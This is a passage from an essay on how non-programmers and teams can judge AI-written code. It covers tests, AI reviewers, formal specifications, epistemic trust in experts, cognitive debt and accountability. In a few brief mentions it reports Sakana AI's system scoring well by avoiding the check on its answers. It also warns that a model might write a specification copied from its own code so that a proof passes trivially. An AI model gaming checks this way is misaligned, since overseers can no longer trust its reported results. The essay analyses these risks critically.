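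This conflicts less with Anthropic's 1% figure than it appears to. A reported bug can be real without being a vulnerability, and Anthropic's engineers were judging whether findings were correct, usually in code they were already working on. OpenSSL and curl receive reports from strangers using many tools, and several people may report the same bug.

### What the reviewer has not been told

Many of these flaws break rules that apply to almost any program. In the most serious of the 12 OpenSSL flaws, the library copied a value from a message into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it would fit. A reviewer can recognise this mistake without knowing what the message was for. Other code is wrong only because it breaks a rule that appears nowhere in the code, and Zietsman tested how well AI reviewers find such faults.

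Zietsman planted one fault in each of several short Python functions and had AI models review each function five times. Claude found textbook faults, such as a mistake about leap years, every time. A second set of functions broke conventions in fields such as insurance, tax and finance. Claude found three of these faults in all five reviews and another in four of the five. It never found the last, in a function that estimated interest rates between known dates with a straight line where the market uses a different curve. In all five reviews, it called the calculation correct and raised a concern about sorting instead.

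The third set went to four AI tools, with these results out of five attempts:

| Rule that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much reserve fuel an aircraft needs | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| When the day starts in the gas trade | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical codes can be the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| How to check a ship's identity number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
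| How to calculate an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function swapped the reserves for jets and piston aircraft. Claude missed the error in every review and each time stated the swapped figures as the official rule.

These experiments are very small, and Zietsman chose the faults to test the idea, so they can't show how often AI reviewers fail in ordinary work. Newer models' training data may also cover more of these conventions, but it can't include a rule that a company has never published, such as the month its financial year begins.

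A second AI reviewer, like a second human reader, is worth having if it catches faults that the first misses. Claude gave the same wrong answer about the fuel rule all five times. Adding Gemini would have caught that fault, but no combination of the four AI reviewers would have caught the wrong medical code.

Clinton says Anthropic's review agents don't share biases and blind spots, because each has its own narrow task. Narrow tasks probably stop agents from overlooking things they would recognise if they paid attention. But if the agents all run on the same model, separate instructions don't give any of them a fact the model never learned. They would have to look it up or be told it.

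Telling them can be easy. In Zietsman's first attempt at the second experiment, comments in the code stated the conventions, so the reviewer only had to compare the code with the comments. Zietsman had to remove the comments to make the test fair. The analyst, who knows the rule about the financial year better than any low-level programmer does, could likewise add one line about it to her request.

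AI reviewers can help the specialist because they are strongest on general faults in low-level code, which she can't see, and weakest on the unwritten rules of her own field, which she knows. An AI reviewer that is good at C would probably flag the 32-bit total in the averaging routine, because programmers have warned about it publicly for years. She would then have to take the warning seriously. She might ignore a warning that the total "may lose precision", thinking the error was in the seventh decimal place, but if the warning was that the count stops at 16,777,216, she could confirm it with one test.

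### What a proof proves

A proof can cover every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs that somebody tries. In formal verification, a specification states precisely what the program must do, and a proof shows in small logical steps that the code does it. A program called a checker, or verifier, confirms that each step follows from the ones before. Because the checker rejects any bad step, nobody has to trust the proof's author, and a model can fail many times at writing a proof without doing any harm.

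For the averaging routine, the obvious specification is that for any list of *n* records *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ, each 0 or 1, the result must be

(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n*

in exact arithmetic. The routine can't meet this, and the file of 20 million parcels is a counterexample. But the repaired routine with a 64-bit total can't meet it either. If one parcel out of three arrives on time, the exact average is ⅓, which has no exact binary form, so any floating-point answer is slightly off. The specification therefore needs a tolerance. It could require the result to be within a millionth of the exact average for every file of up to a billion records. The 64-bit version meets that requirement and the 32-bit version doesn't.

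Someone might instead write the specification in 32-bit arithmetic. The result would then have to equal the total obtained by adding the records in order with 32-bit addition, divided by *n*. The faulty routine computes exactly this, so there is a valid proof that it meets the specification, and the checker would accept that proof.

| What the specification requires | 32-bit total | 64-bit total |
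|---|---|---|
| The exact average | Fails | Fails |
| Within a millionth of the exact average | Fails | Meets it |
| The result of adding in 32 bits | Meets it | Fails |

Under the last specification, 0.839 is the right answer for the parcels and 0.900 is wrong. A model asked to write both the specification and the code might well produce something like it, because it is easy to prove that code meets a specification copied from it. The statistician needs to notice which specification the code was proved to meet, even if she doesn't follow the proof. She can judge "within a millionth of the exact average" because it is a statement about averages. To judge the 32-bit specification, she would need the same knowledge she lacked when she read the routine.

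### Programs written only as specifications

*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) describes an extreme version of this approach, an experimental language of the same name in which the programmer writes only specifications. A conventional program translates them into statements to prove, and an AI model writes both the code and the proofs. Dafny, an existing verification system, checks the result, and the model tries again until everything passes. The model can't change the statements, and the system rejects any solution that uses commands for assuming something without proof.

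A specification can still leave a gap for the model to fill as it likes. Suppose someone specifies the largest number in a list only as a number that is at least as large as every member. For the list 3, 7, 5, the answer could be 7, but 8 and 100 would also do. Djinnlang therefore requires the model to prove that the specification is unambiguous. In symbols, if *q*(*x*, *o*) means that the specification allows output *o* for input *x*, then for every valid input

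*q*(*x*, *o*₁) and *q*(*x*, *o*₂) together imply *o*₁ = *o*₂.

The model must also prove that at least one output exists. The incomplete specification fails the first requirement because it allows both 7 and 8 for the same list. Adding that the answer must be a member of the list leaves only 7. Henniger and colleagues argue that when a specification meets both requirements, nobody needs to read the generated code to know what it computes, because only one output is allowed for each input.

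This requirement would rule out the statistician's tolerance, because many numbers lie within a millionth of 0.9. She could instead ask for the count of punctual parcels as a whole number. Dafny's ordinary whole numbers have no maximum, so that count couldn't stop at 16,777,216. But the requirement only prevents people from leaving the answer open, and they could still ask precisely for the wrong one. It would still allow the 32-bit specification, which permits exactly one answer for each file, or a request for a sales report covering the wrong twelve months.

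Henniger and colleagues propose stating the same requirement in several ways. If the statements conflict, no program can satisfy them all, and the proof fails before anyone uses the program. The statistician could add that duplicating every record must leave the average unchanged, which would contradict the 32-bit specification. The same property made a good test, but a proof would apply it to files of every size.

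The researchers specified a Sudoku solver, a data compressor and an interpreter for a small programming language, which together required 256 proofs and pieces of code. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each completed all 256. GPT-6 Astra also completed the 2,106 proofs and pieces of code needed for Djinnlang's own translator, at an estimated cost of $1,950. Failed proofs exposed four mistakes in the translator's specification while the researchers were still drafting it.

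Proof still takes much more time and money than ordinary compiling. For the three smaller programs, including one round of work to make them faster, Claude took about 21 hours and cost $1,026 at list prices, while GPT-6 Astra took 33 minutes and cost $47. GPT-6 Astra's programs were also much slower. On the hardest Sudoku puzzles, Claude's final solver took 0.13 seconds and GPT-6 Astra's took 48 seconds. Both solvers had valid proofs because the specification covered only their answers, not their speed. Users can easily measure speed, but it is a more serious problem if an attacker can learn a secret from a program's timing, and Djinnlang has no way to forbid that.

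### What people still have to trust

A proof also depends on software that nobody has proved correct. Djinnlang's users have to trust Dafny and the tools beneath it, the translator, and the code that connects the program to files, screens and networks. CompCert's users found that faults can occur just outside the part that a proof covers. But many projects can share one checker, so its faults have a good chance of being found. Each project needs its own specification, so the specification is the weakest point for most users.

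A person who checks the specification instead of the code saves little reading with two of the programs in *Djinnlang*. The compressor's specification has 81 lines, while GPT-6 Astra's first version of the code has 72. The translator has 4,088 lines of specification and 4,715 of code. The saving grows when the model writes longer, faster code. AI also wrote the specifications of the three smaller programs, and the researchers had to check them carefully.

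Whether a specification is easier to judge than the code depends more on its vocabulary than on its length. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a specification language for people who can't read the generated code. The system, Astrogator, works with Ansible, a language for setting up computers. The user confirms a precise statement of the task that reads almost like English, and Astrogator checks the generated program against it. On 21 tasks, it verified correct programs in 83% of cases and identified incorrect ones in 92%.

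One of the faults in the AI-written programs shows why this can help. The task was to give a setting a new value. Some programs searched the settings file for any line that began with `key` instead of `key=`, so they could also overwrite a different setting called `keys`. A user could easily miss that in the code, but the statement "Set `key` to this value and change nothing else" is much easier to judge. However, the 21 tasks measured how well the system sorts programs, not how often a user would confirm a statement that didn't match what she meant.

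### Is the new object easier to judge?

With each substitute, the expert judges something other than the code. She judges the inputs and expected answers of a test, the findings of an AI reviewer and whether it had the facts it needed, or the specification of a proof. For the averaging routine, the statistician would find any of these easier than reading C. So the fifth premise is false in her case if she tests at full size, understands the reviewer's warning or chooses a specification about averages.

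The same can be true of much more complicated code. The analyst will never be able to judge the memory handling in her data library, but the interface of its grouping function fits in one sentence, and she can tell whether "one total for each region, equal to the sum of that region's sales" is what she wants. "The program never reads or writes outside its own data" is also a short requirement, even if it is hard to tell from the code whether the program meets it. In cases like these, a checker could determine whether the code meets the requirement, which she can't do herself.

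An expert can investigate a finding from an AI reviewer, but a report with no findings is harder to judge because it looks the same whether the code is sound or the reviewer missed a fault. She would need to know how good the reviewer is. Anthropic's security team tests its new AI reviewers by trying to slip malicious changes past them, and until it trusts them, it lets them only suggest comments for human approval. These tests measure the reviewers without anyone having to read every change, but they require people who know which malicious changes to try.

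Design faults are still hard to find with tests or proofs. Neither can reveal the twelve copies of the rounding rule if it covers only the reports' figures. An AI reviewer that can search the whole project might find them. Someone would then have to decide whether the twelve reports should follow one rule, and an accountant may be better able to judge that than a programmer.

Missing requirements are the hardest to notice. In Mousavi and colleagues' experiment, 44 developers wrote programs that opened a secure connection without checking the server's name, and hardly any of them suspected a problem. If they had written specifications instead, most would presumably have left out the same check, and a valid proof would have made the programs look safer than they were. A specialist can agree with every line of such a specification and still not know that one is missing. A security expert could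 include the check in a standard specification for secure connections, and everyone who used that specification would get it.

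## Does it matter who can judge the code, as long as someone can?

A programmer who uses a security expert's standard specification doesn't need to know why a secure connection has to check the server's name, because she can rely on the expert, who does. If one person's knowledge can protect thousands of others, a profession may need only a few people who can judge each kind of code. Everyone else then needs good reasons to trust them, and somebody has to train their successors.

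### Why relying on others is rational

In the classic philosophy paper *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that a person can have good reason to believe something without having any evidence for it herself, as long as she has good reason to believe that someone else has the evidence. He thought it was sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because people who insist on working everything out themselves lack the training to weigh the evidence and end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

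Experts depend on each other too. Hardwig's main example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years preparing the equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data, then split into five groups to analyse it. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how a particular number in the paper was calculated. Large software projects are much the same. Nobody expects the analyst to have checked the language runtime that her sales report depends on.

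But Hardwig added that if one person trusts a second, who trusts a third, the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence. When the analyst uses a well-run data library, she trusts its maintainers, and they trust a colleague who read the memory-handling code. If an agent instead writes her a private grouping function, she trusts the team leader who approved it, and he trusted some passing tests and an AI reviewer that found no problems. If the tests were good, the chain still ends in evidence, although nobody has read the code. If they only repeated the agent's misunderstanding, nobody in the chain has any evidence, and the analyst can't tell from her position which case she is in.

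She could ask another expert whether the team leader's checks were adequate, but as Hardwig pointed out, this only makes the chain longer. To judge the checks herself, she would need to know much of what the expert knows.

### Five reasons to trust an expert, applied to AI

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) was more hopeful about what non-experts can find out. He asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence she might use: the two experts' arguments, interests, and track records, appraisals of their expertise, and agreement from other experts. The statistician would face this choice if one AI model approved her averaging routine and another warned her about it.

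She could start with the models' arguments. She can't check most of what they say about C, but she can notice whether only one model answers the other's objections. Goldman considered this a fair, if inconclusive, sign of greater expertise. He trusted speed and polish much less, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses have both. Language models can also defend almost anything fluently. An argument helps her most when it contains a claim she can test, such as the number at which the count stops.

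Agreement from other experts counts only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman's example was a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word. To see how this works for code, let *H* mean that the code is correct, and let *X* and *Y* mean that two reviewers approve it. The odds that the code is correct, after both approvals, are the odds beforehand multiplied by

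P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*) × P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*).

The second fraction is what *Y* adds. It equals 1, and so adds nothing, whenever *Y* is as likely to follow *X* into a mistake as into a correct verdict. Suppose that half of all changes are faulty, and that the first reviewer approves 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the faulty ones. Her approval raises the chance that a change is correct from 50% to 75%. A second approval then has these effects:

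| Second reviewer | Approves correct code that the first approved | Approves faulty code that the first approved | Chance the code is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the first | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Shares many of her blind spots | 95% | 70% | 80% |
| Judges independently | 90% | 30% | 90% |

Five reviews by the same model are closer to the table's top row than to its bottom row. Zietsman's fuel test showed this when Claude made the same mistake five times. A person who approves a change because the AI reviewer had no comments is also just repeating its verdict. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that people who serve as experts should judge the evidence for themselves, even if the rest of us needn't. The table gives one reason for a team to want this from its reviewers.

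University degrees and professional licences are appraisals by other experts. The nearest equivalents for AI are benchmarks and outside evaluations, such as METR's study in which maintainers reviewed patches without knowing who wrote them. These are useful, but a score applies only to one version of a model on one set of tasks, and the company may replace that version within months. They also require someone competent enough to carry them out.

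Goldman cited a study of research on new cancer drugs to show how interests can matter. In it, 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Much of the evidence about AI-written code comes from companies that sell coding models or tools for checking them, so programmers have good reason to discount some of it. A model has no financial interests, but its training or scoring can still reward the wrong thing, as when Sakana AI's system scored well by avoiding the check on its answers.

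Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence. Few people today can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right has earned some trust, even from people who can't follow the calculations. lord.technology's *What Becomes Expensive When Code Becomes Cheap* (2026) describes programmers relying on track records more than before. Tidy code and thorough documentation used to suggest care because they took effort, but a model can now produce both in minutes. So the writer looks at a project's history and at how its maintainers respond to problems.

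This works well for crashes and slow programs, because users notice them, but badly for faults that give believable wrong answers. If a routine reports that 84% of parcels arrived on time when 90% did, and nobody finds out, the error never counts against the routine or the model that wrote it.

### What a team can forget

A team can rely on its members' different knowledge only if that knowledge exists and the members know who has it. Storey distinguishes three ways this can go wrong. Technical debt is in the code and makes the system harder to change. Cognitive debt is in people, who no longer understand the system well enough to work on it together. Intent debt is in the documentation, which is missing or out of date, so nobody can look up what the system is for or why it works as it does.

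The company with twelve rounding functions could have all three kinds of debt. The twelve copies are technical debt, and if nobody knows there are twelve, the team has cognitive debt too. If nobody recorded which reports must follow tax law, the team also has intent debt and can't tell which copies are safe to merge. An agent could tidy up the code in minutes, but it couldn't recover a reason that no one wrote down. Storey points out that such reasons are easiest to record when people make the decision, and sometimes impossible to recover later.

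Storey saw this happen to a student team building a product for an entrepreneurship course. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together. This is only one anecdote, and student projects were confused long before AI. Storey accepts that cognitive debt isn't new and that no one person ever had to understand a whole system, but argues that a team's understanding can now fall behind its code more quickly.

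Working programmers tell similar stories. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources from February 2025 to September 2026, most of them articles by practitioners. The sources repeatedly describe a gap in understanding that stays hidden because the code works, the tests pass and new features keep appearing. Polished code can also give the impression that somebody understands it. The gap shows when something breaks or has to change. One source contrasts a ten-minute repair by someone who knows the system with a four-hour investigation by people who don't.

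The sources can't show how common this is, because people who write articles about AI are often enthusiasts or sceptics, and the researchers chose not to count how many sources made each point.

Practitioners propose three main ways to prevent the problem:

- *Smaller changes.* One developer never generates more code than he or she can review in a sitting.
- *Comprehension checks before merging.* A team might require at least one person to understand each change fully. One developer's setup has the agent quiz people about the code and block the change until they can explain it.
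- *Recorded reasons.* Whoever makes a change writes down what problem it solves, why they chose this approach, and which unusual cases they know about.

A quiz might have helped the statistician. She could have explained every step of her routine and still missed the fault, but an agent that knew C might have asked her what would happen with 20 million records. A written record would have helped only if someone had noted the assumption that files would stay small.

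All of these are proposals, and Tavantzis and colleagues call for studies of whether they work in real companies. The nearest evidence comes from Ma and colleagues' trial, which gave agents a list of existing functions, and from the few students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment who accepted changes one file at a time. Neither experiment followed a team at work. In a proper trial, researchers could randomly assign comprehension checks to some teams, then test months later whether those teams were better at finding planted faults.

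Tavantzis and colleagues also warn against using comprehension scores to judge individuals. A programmer has good reason to hide that she doesn't understand something if admitting it might lose her a bonus.

### Will most code go unread?

Two years ago the engineer Addy Osmani advised programmers to review every line that AI wrote, but in *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) he no longer does. He expects line-by-line reading to end for most code in every industry, as soon as people there have other grounds for trusting it. Nobody can certify a model as engineers certify a code generator, because a model doesn't reliably produce the same output twice, so the trust has to come from the checks around it. How fast this happens will depend on how hard it is to check work nobody has read and to undo a failure the checks miss. Osmani says he isn't neutral, because he helps build a tool that writes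 code.

Osmani thinks every change still needs some kind of review and a person who owns the decision to release it. In *Own the Outer Loop*, he describes that person's work as setting the rules agents must follow, deciding how much of their output to sample, and keeping records that others can audit. In *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* (2026), he still recommends that people read code where automated checks break down, or where someone has to judge how easy the code will be to maintain.

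In the Thoughtworks podcast *AI-generated code*, the consultant Razin Memon predicts that code will stop being relevant in about 2028, as specifications and the tools around agents improve. Some engineers already think they won't need the skills they are losing. According to Storey, some people argue that teams often don't need to understand their code at all, because managers have always had to trust people whose work they couldn't check.

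The comparison with managers is less reassuring than it seems. A manager's trust is reasonable when the staff understand the work, which is Hardwig's condition. If the staff are just trusting the agents, the manager needs another source of evidence.

On the other side, some of the practitioners in Tavantzis and colleagues' review think reviewers must still write code regularly themselves to be able to supervise AI. Caer Sanders, Memon's colleague and opponent in the podcast, thinks paying attention to code will always matter. Code Simplicity's *Does code quality even matter anymore?* argues that AI models need code with an understandable structure just as people do, so it should be readable even if only machines read it. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, sees review mainly as a way for people to steer a project and learn each other's views of it, rather than as a way to catch bugs. Better bug-finding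 tools wouldn't replace that, though a team could have the same conversations about a design before the code is written.

Osmani and his critics disagree partly about timing. His prediction is conditional, so someone who thinks today's checks are too weak can accept it and still keep reading the code. The claim that reviewers must keep coding is harder to settle. Experiments on learning give it some support, but none has measured how much practice an experienced reviewer needs.

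### A script, a payment system and a medical device

Osmani's two costs lead to a rough rule. Reading a change is worthwhile if the chance that it reveals a fault the other checks missed, multiplied by the cost of that fault, is more than the cost of reading. Suppose half an hour of a competent reader's time costs £40. With invented but plausible costs for a fault, this is what each reading would save on average:

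| | Cost of a missed fault | Reading finds one in 200 changes | Reading finds one in 2,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway script | £100 | 50p | 5p |
| Payment system | £20,000 | £100 | £10 |
| Medical device | £10 million | £50,000 | £5,000 |

With the weaker checks, the company should read the changes to its payment system and its medical device. If the checks improve tenfold, reading an average change to the payment system is no longer worth the cost, but the company should still read changes to the device. The same technology could therefore end line-by-line reading in one industry decades before another. The calculation assumes that the reader can recognise the faults in question, because someone who can't saves nothing in any row, however much is at stake.

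For a throwaway script, hardly anyone needs to judge the code. Suppose the analyst wants to sort 300 photographs of shops into folders by region. She can look through the folders afterwards and, if the script makes a mess, start again from a copy. She needs to be able to judge the result and to know that she has a copy. The developer in threedots.tech's *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it* similarly considered 50,000 generated lines that seemed to work ready to use in a side project, but thought the risk of an outage was too great to leave them unread in a commercial product.

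It is easier to throw away a script than to reverse a decision based on it. If the company dismisses a delivery contractor because the statistician's routine returned 84%, deleting the routine won't undo the dismissal. So someone also has to judge what people will use the answer for.

A payment system needs several kinds of judge. An accountant who compares the shop's records with the bank's every evening could catch a double charge without seeing any code, and the shop can then refund the customer. But nobody can take back stolen card details, so a security specialist has to judge the code that protects them. Someone who knows the customers has to ask what happens when they press the pay button twice. And at least one programmer should understand the system well enough to repair it quickly, because a fault will keep charging people twice until somebody stops it.

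A failure in a medical device, such as a drug pump, may be impossible to undo. A doctor has to judge the dose limits and what the pump should do when something goes wrong. A low-level programmer has to judge the timing and the number formats, since a pump that added tiny doses to a 32-bit total could eventually stop counting them. Someone outside the project should judge whether the tests, proofs and reviews together provide enough evidence. None of these people could do the others' jobs, but each has to know what to ask the others. Good checks lower the risk, but people still have to make these judgments, because even a pump that gave the right dose 99.99% of the time would get 100 doses wrong in every million.

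### Where will the next judges come from?

The pump's maker can hire a low-level programmer today because somebody gave that person simple work many years ago. If agents now do the simple work, companies have less reason to hire juniors. Each company can also save money by letting others do the training and hiring people once they are experienced, but this fails if they all do it.

A shortage would take a long time to appear. In a hypothetical speciality with 1,000 experts, each of whom works for 30 years after a ten-year apprenticeship, about 33 retire every year and 33 newcomers replace them. If companies cut their intake of apprentices to 10 a year, the number of experts stays the same for the first ten years, because people already in training keep qualifying. After that, it falls by about 23 a year. In year 15 there are still about 880 experts, and employers might only then begin to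 notice. Even if they restored the old intake at once, the number would keep falling to about 650 in year 25, when the new apprentices finished.

The profession might manage well with 650 experts, or with far fewer, if AI systems take over more of the checking. But it would have to bet on that ten or twenty years in advance. A small group of experts is also fragile. Storey's warning signs include a system that only one or two people understand, whose colleagues worry about what would happen if they left. A few experts with the right training can be worth more than a larger group without it, as the earlier calculation with 100 readers showed.

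Freelancers may feel the change first. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, reports from an unfinished interview study that clients increasingly have AI do routine work, then hire freelancers to correct it for less than they used to pay for original work. The same happened to translators. As machine translation improved, much of their work became "post-editing", or repairing a machine's draft, which paid less than translating from scratch. Yet finding the mistakes in a fluent but inaccurate draft can take more care than writing a new one.

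Rajpal thinks this also applies to code, where recognising a plausible bug can require more seniority than writing the function. If so, clients are paying less for the skill they will depend on. Freelancers learn mainly through paid work and have no employer to train them, so they lose practice as well as income. Rajpal fears that agents will then take over the checking too, leaving freelancers with neither their old skill nor a new one.

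This is a position paper, and its argument about software is more a forecast than a measurement. Clients may also pay little for checking because they believe it is easy, in which case a few expensive failures could change their minds. Rajpal recommends that clients pay for the expertise that corrections require and that freelance platforms offer training. Inside companies, practitioners suggest rotating reviewers through unfamiliar parts of a system and having two people retype and discuss a complicated piece of generated code. Both practices take up experienced people's time, which companies hoped to save by using AI.

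### If the service fails or changes

A program written by an agent usually keeps working after the agent becomes unavailable. The analyst's report would still run every morning if her AI supplier went out of business. But her team couldn't change it unless somebody understood the code or another model could take over. One of Tavantzis and colleagues' sources complains that a skill that once needed only a keyboard and a text editor now needs a subscription.

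Teams are fairly unlikely to lose access to AI permanently, because most could switch to another supplier or run an openly available model on their own computers. A short outage at the wrong moment is a more realistic danger. If the payment system began charging people twice while the AI service was down, a team that understood its code might fix the problem in ten minutes, while one that didn't might have to wait for the service to return. Experts might also be hard to hire, because many of the supplier's other customers would be stuck at the same time.

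A service can also change without failing, as Claude Code did when an update caused it to lose the model's earlier reasoning after long pauses. A team that trusted the agent because of its earlier record was then relying on a system that behaved differently. A team could notice some of these changes without reading any code by running a set of past tasks with known answers after every update. The tasks would have needed to include long pauses to catch this one.

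### Who answers for a fault that nobody saw?

Randall says in *Someone still has to sign it* that AI suppliers take on little of the risk of faulty code. They offer to defend customers against claims that a model copied someone's work, within limits and under conditions, but none offers to pay when generated code is wrong, so the customer bears that cost. Randall thinks this is because a supplier can estimate and cap the cost of copyright claims, whereas the cost of a fault depends on the customer's business and could be almost anything.

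Many programmers accept this. An open-source maintainer writes in Adventures in Nodeland that he can use AI to work faster but can't hand over accountability for what he releases. He worries that "I didn't review it, the AI wrote it" will become an acceptable excuse.

It seems harsh to blame the statistician for a fault she had no way of seeing. She tested her routine and read it, and a reasonable person with her training would have approved it too. But a low-level programmer could have found the fault in minutes, and nobody asked one. So it makes more sense to hold responsible whoever decided that her approval was enough for a figure the company would act on. If she made that decision herself, it would be fair to ask whether she knew the limits of her knowledge, but not why she missed a word whose meaning in C she had never learned.

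Some faults can't be detected by anyone, including the experts a careful company would consult. The company may still owe its customers a refund and a repair, even though nobody deserves blame. This is a reason to separate a company's duty to put things right, which it can have whatever it knew, from personal blame, which depends on what someone could have done.

Osmani's requirement that a person own every release helps only if that person can make an informed decision about it. If the owner can't judge the code, doesn't know how good the checks were and has no time to ask, her signature gives users no extra reason to trust the change. She would need evidence she can understand, an expert she can call, and the authority to refuse the release.
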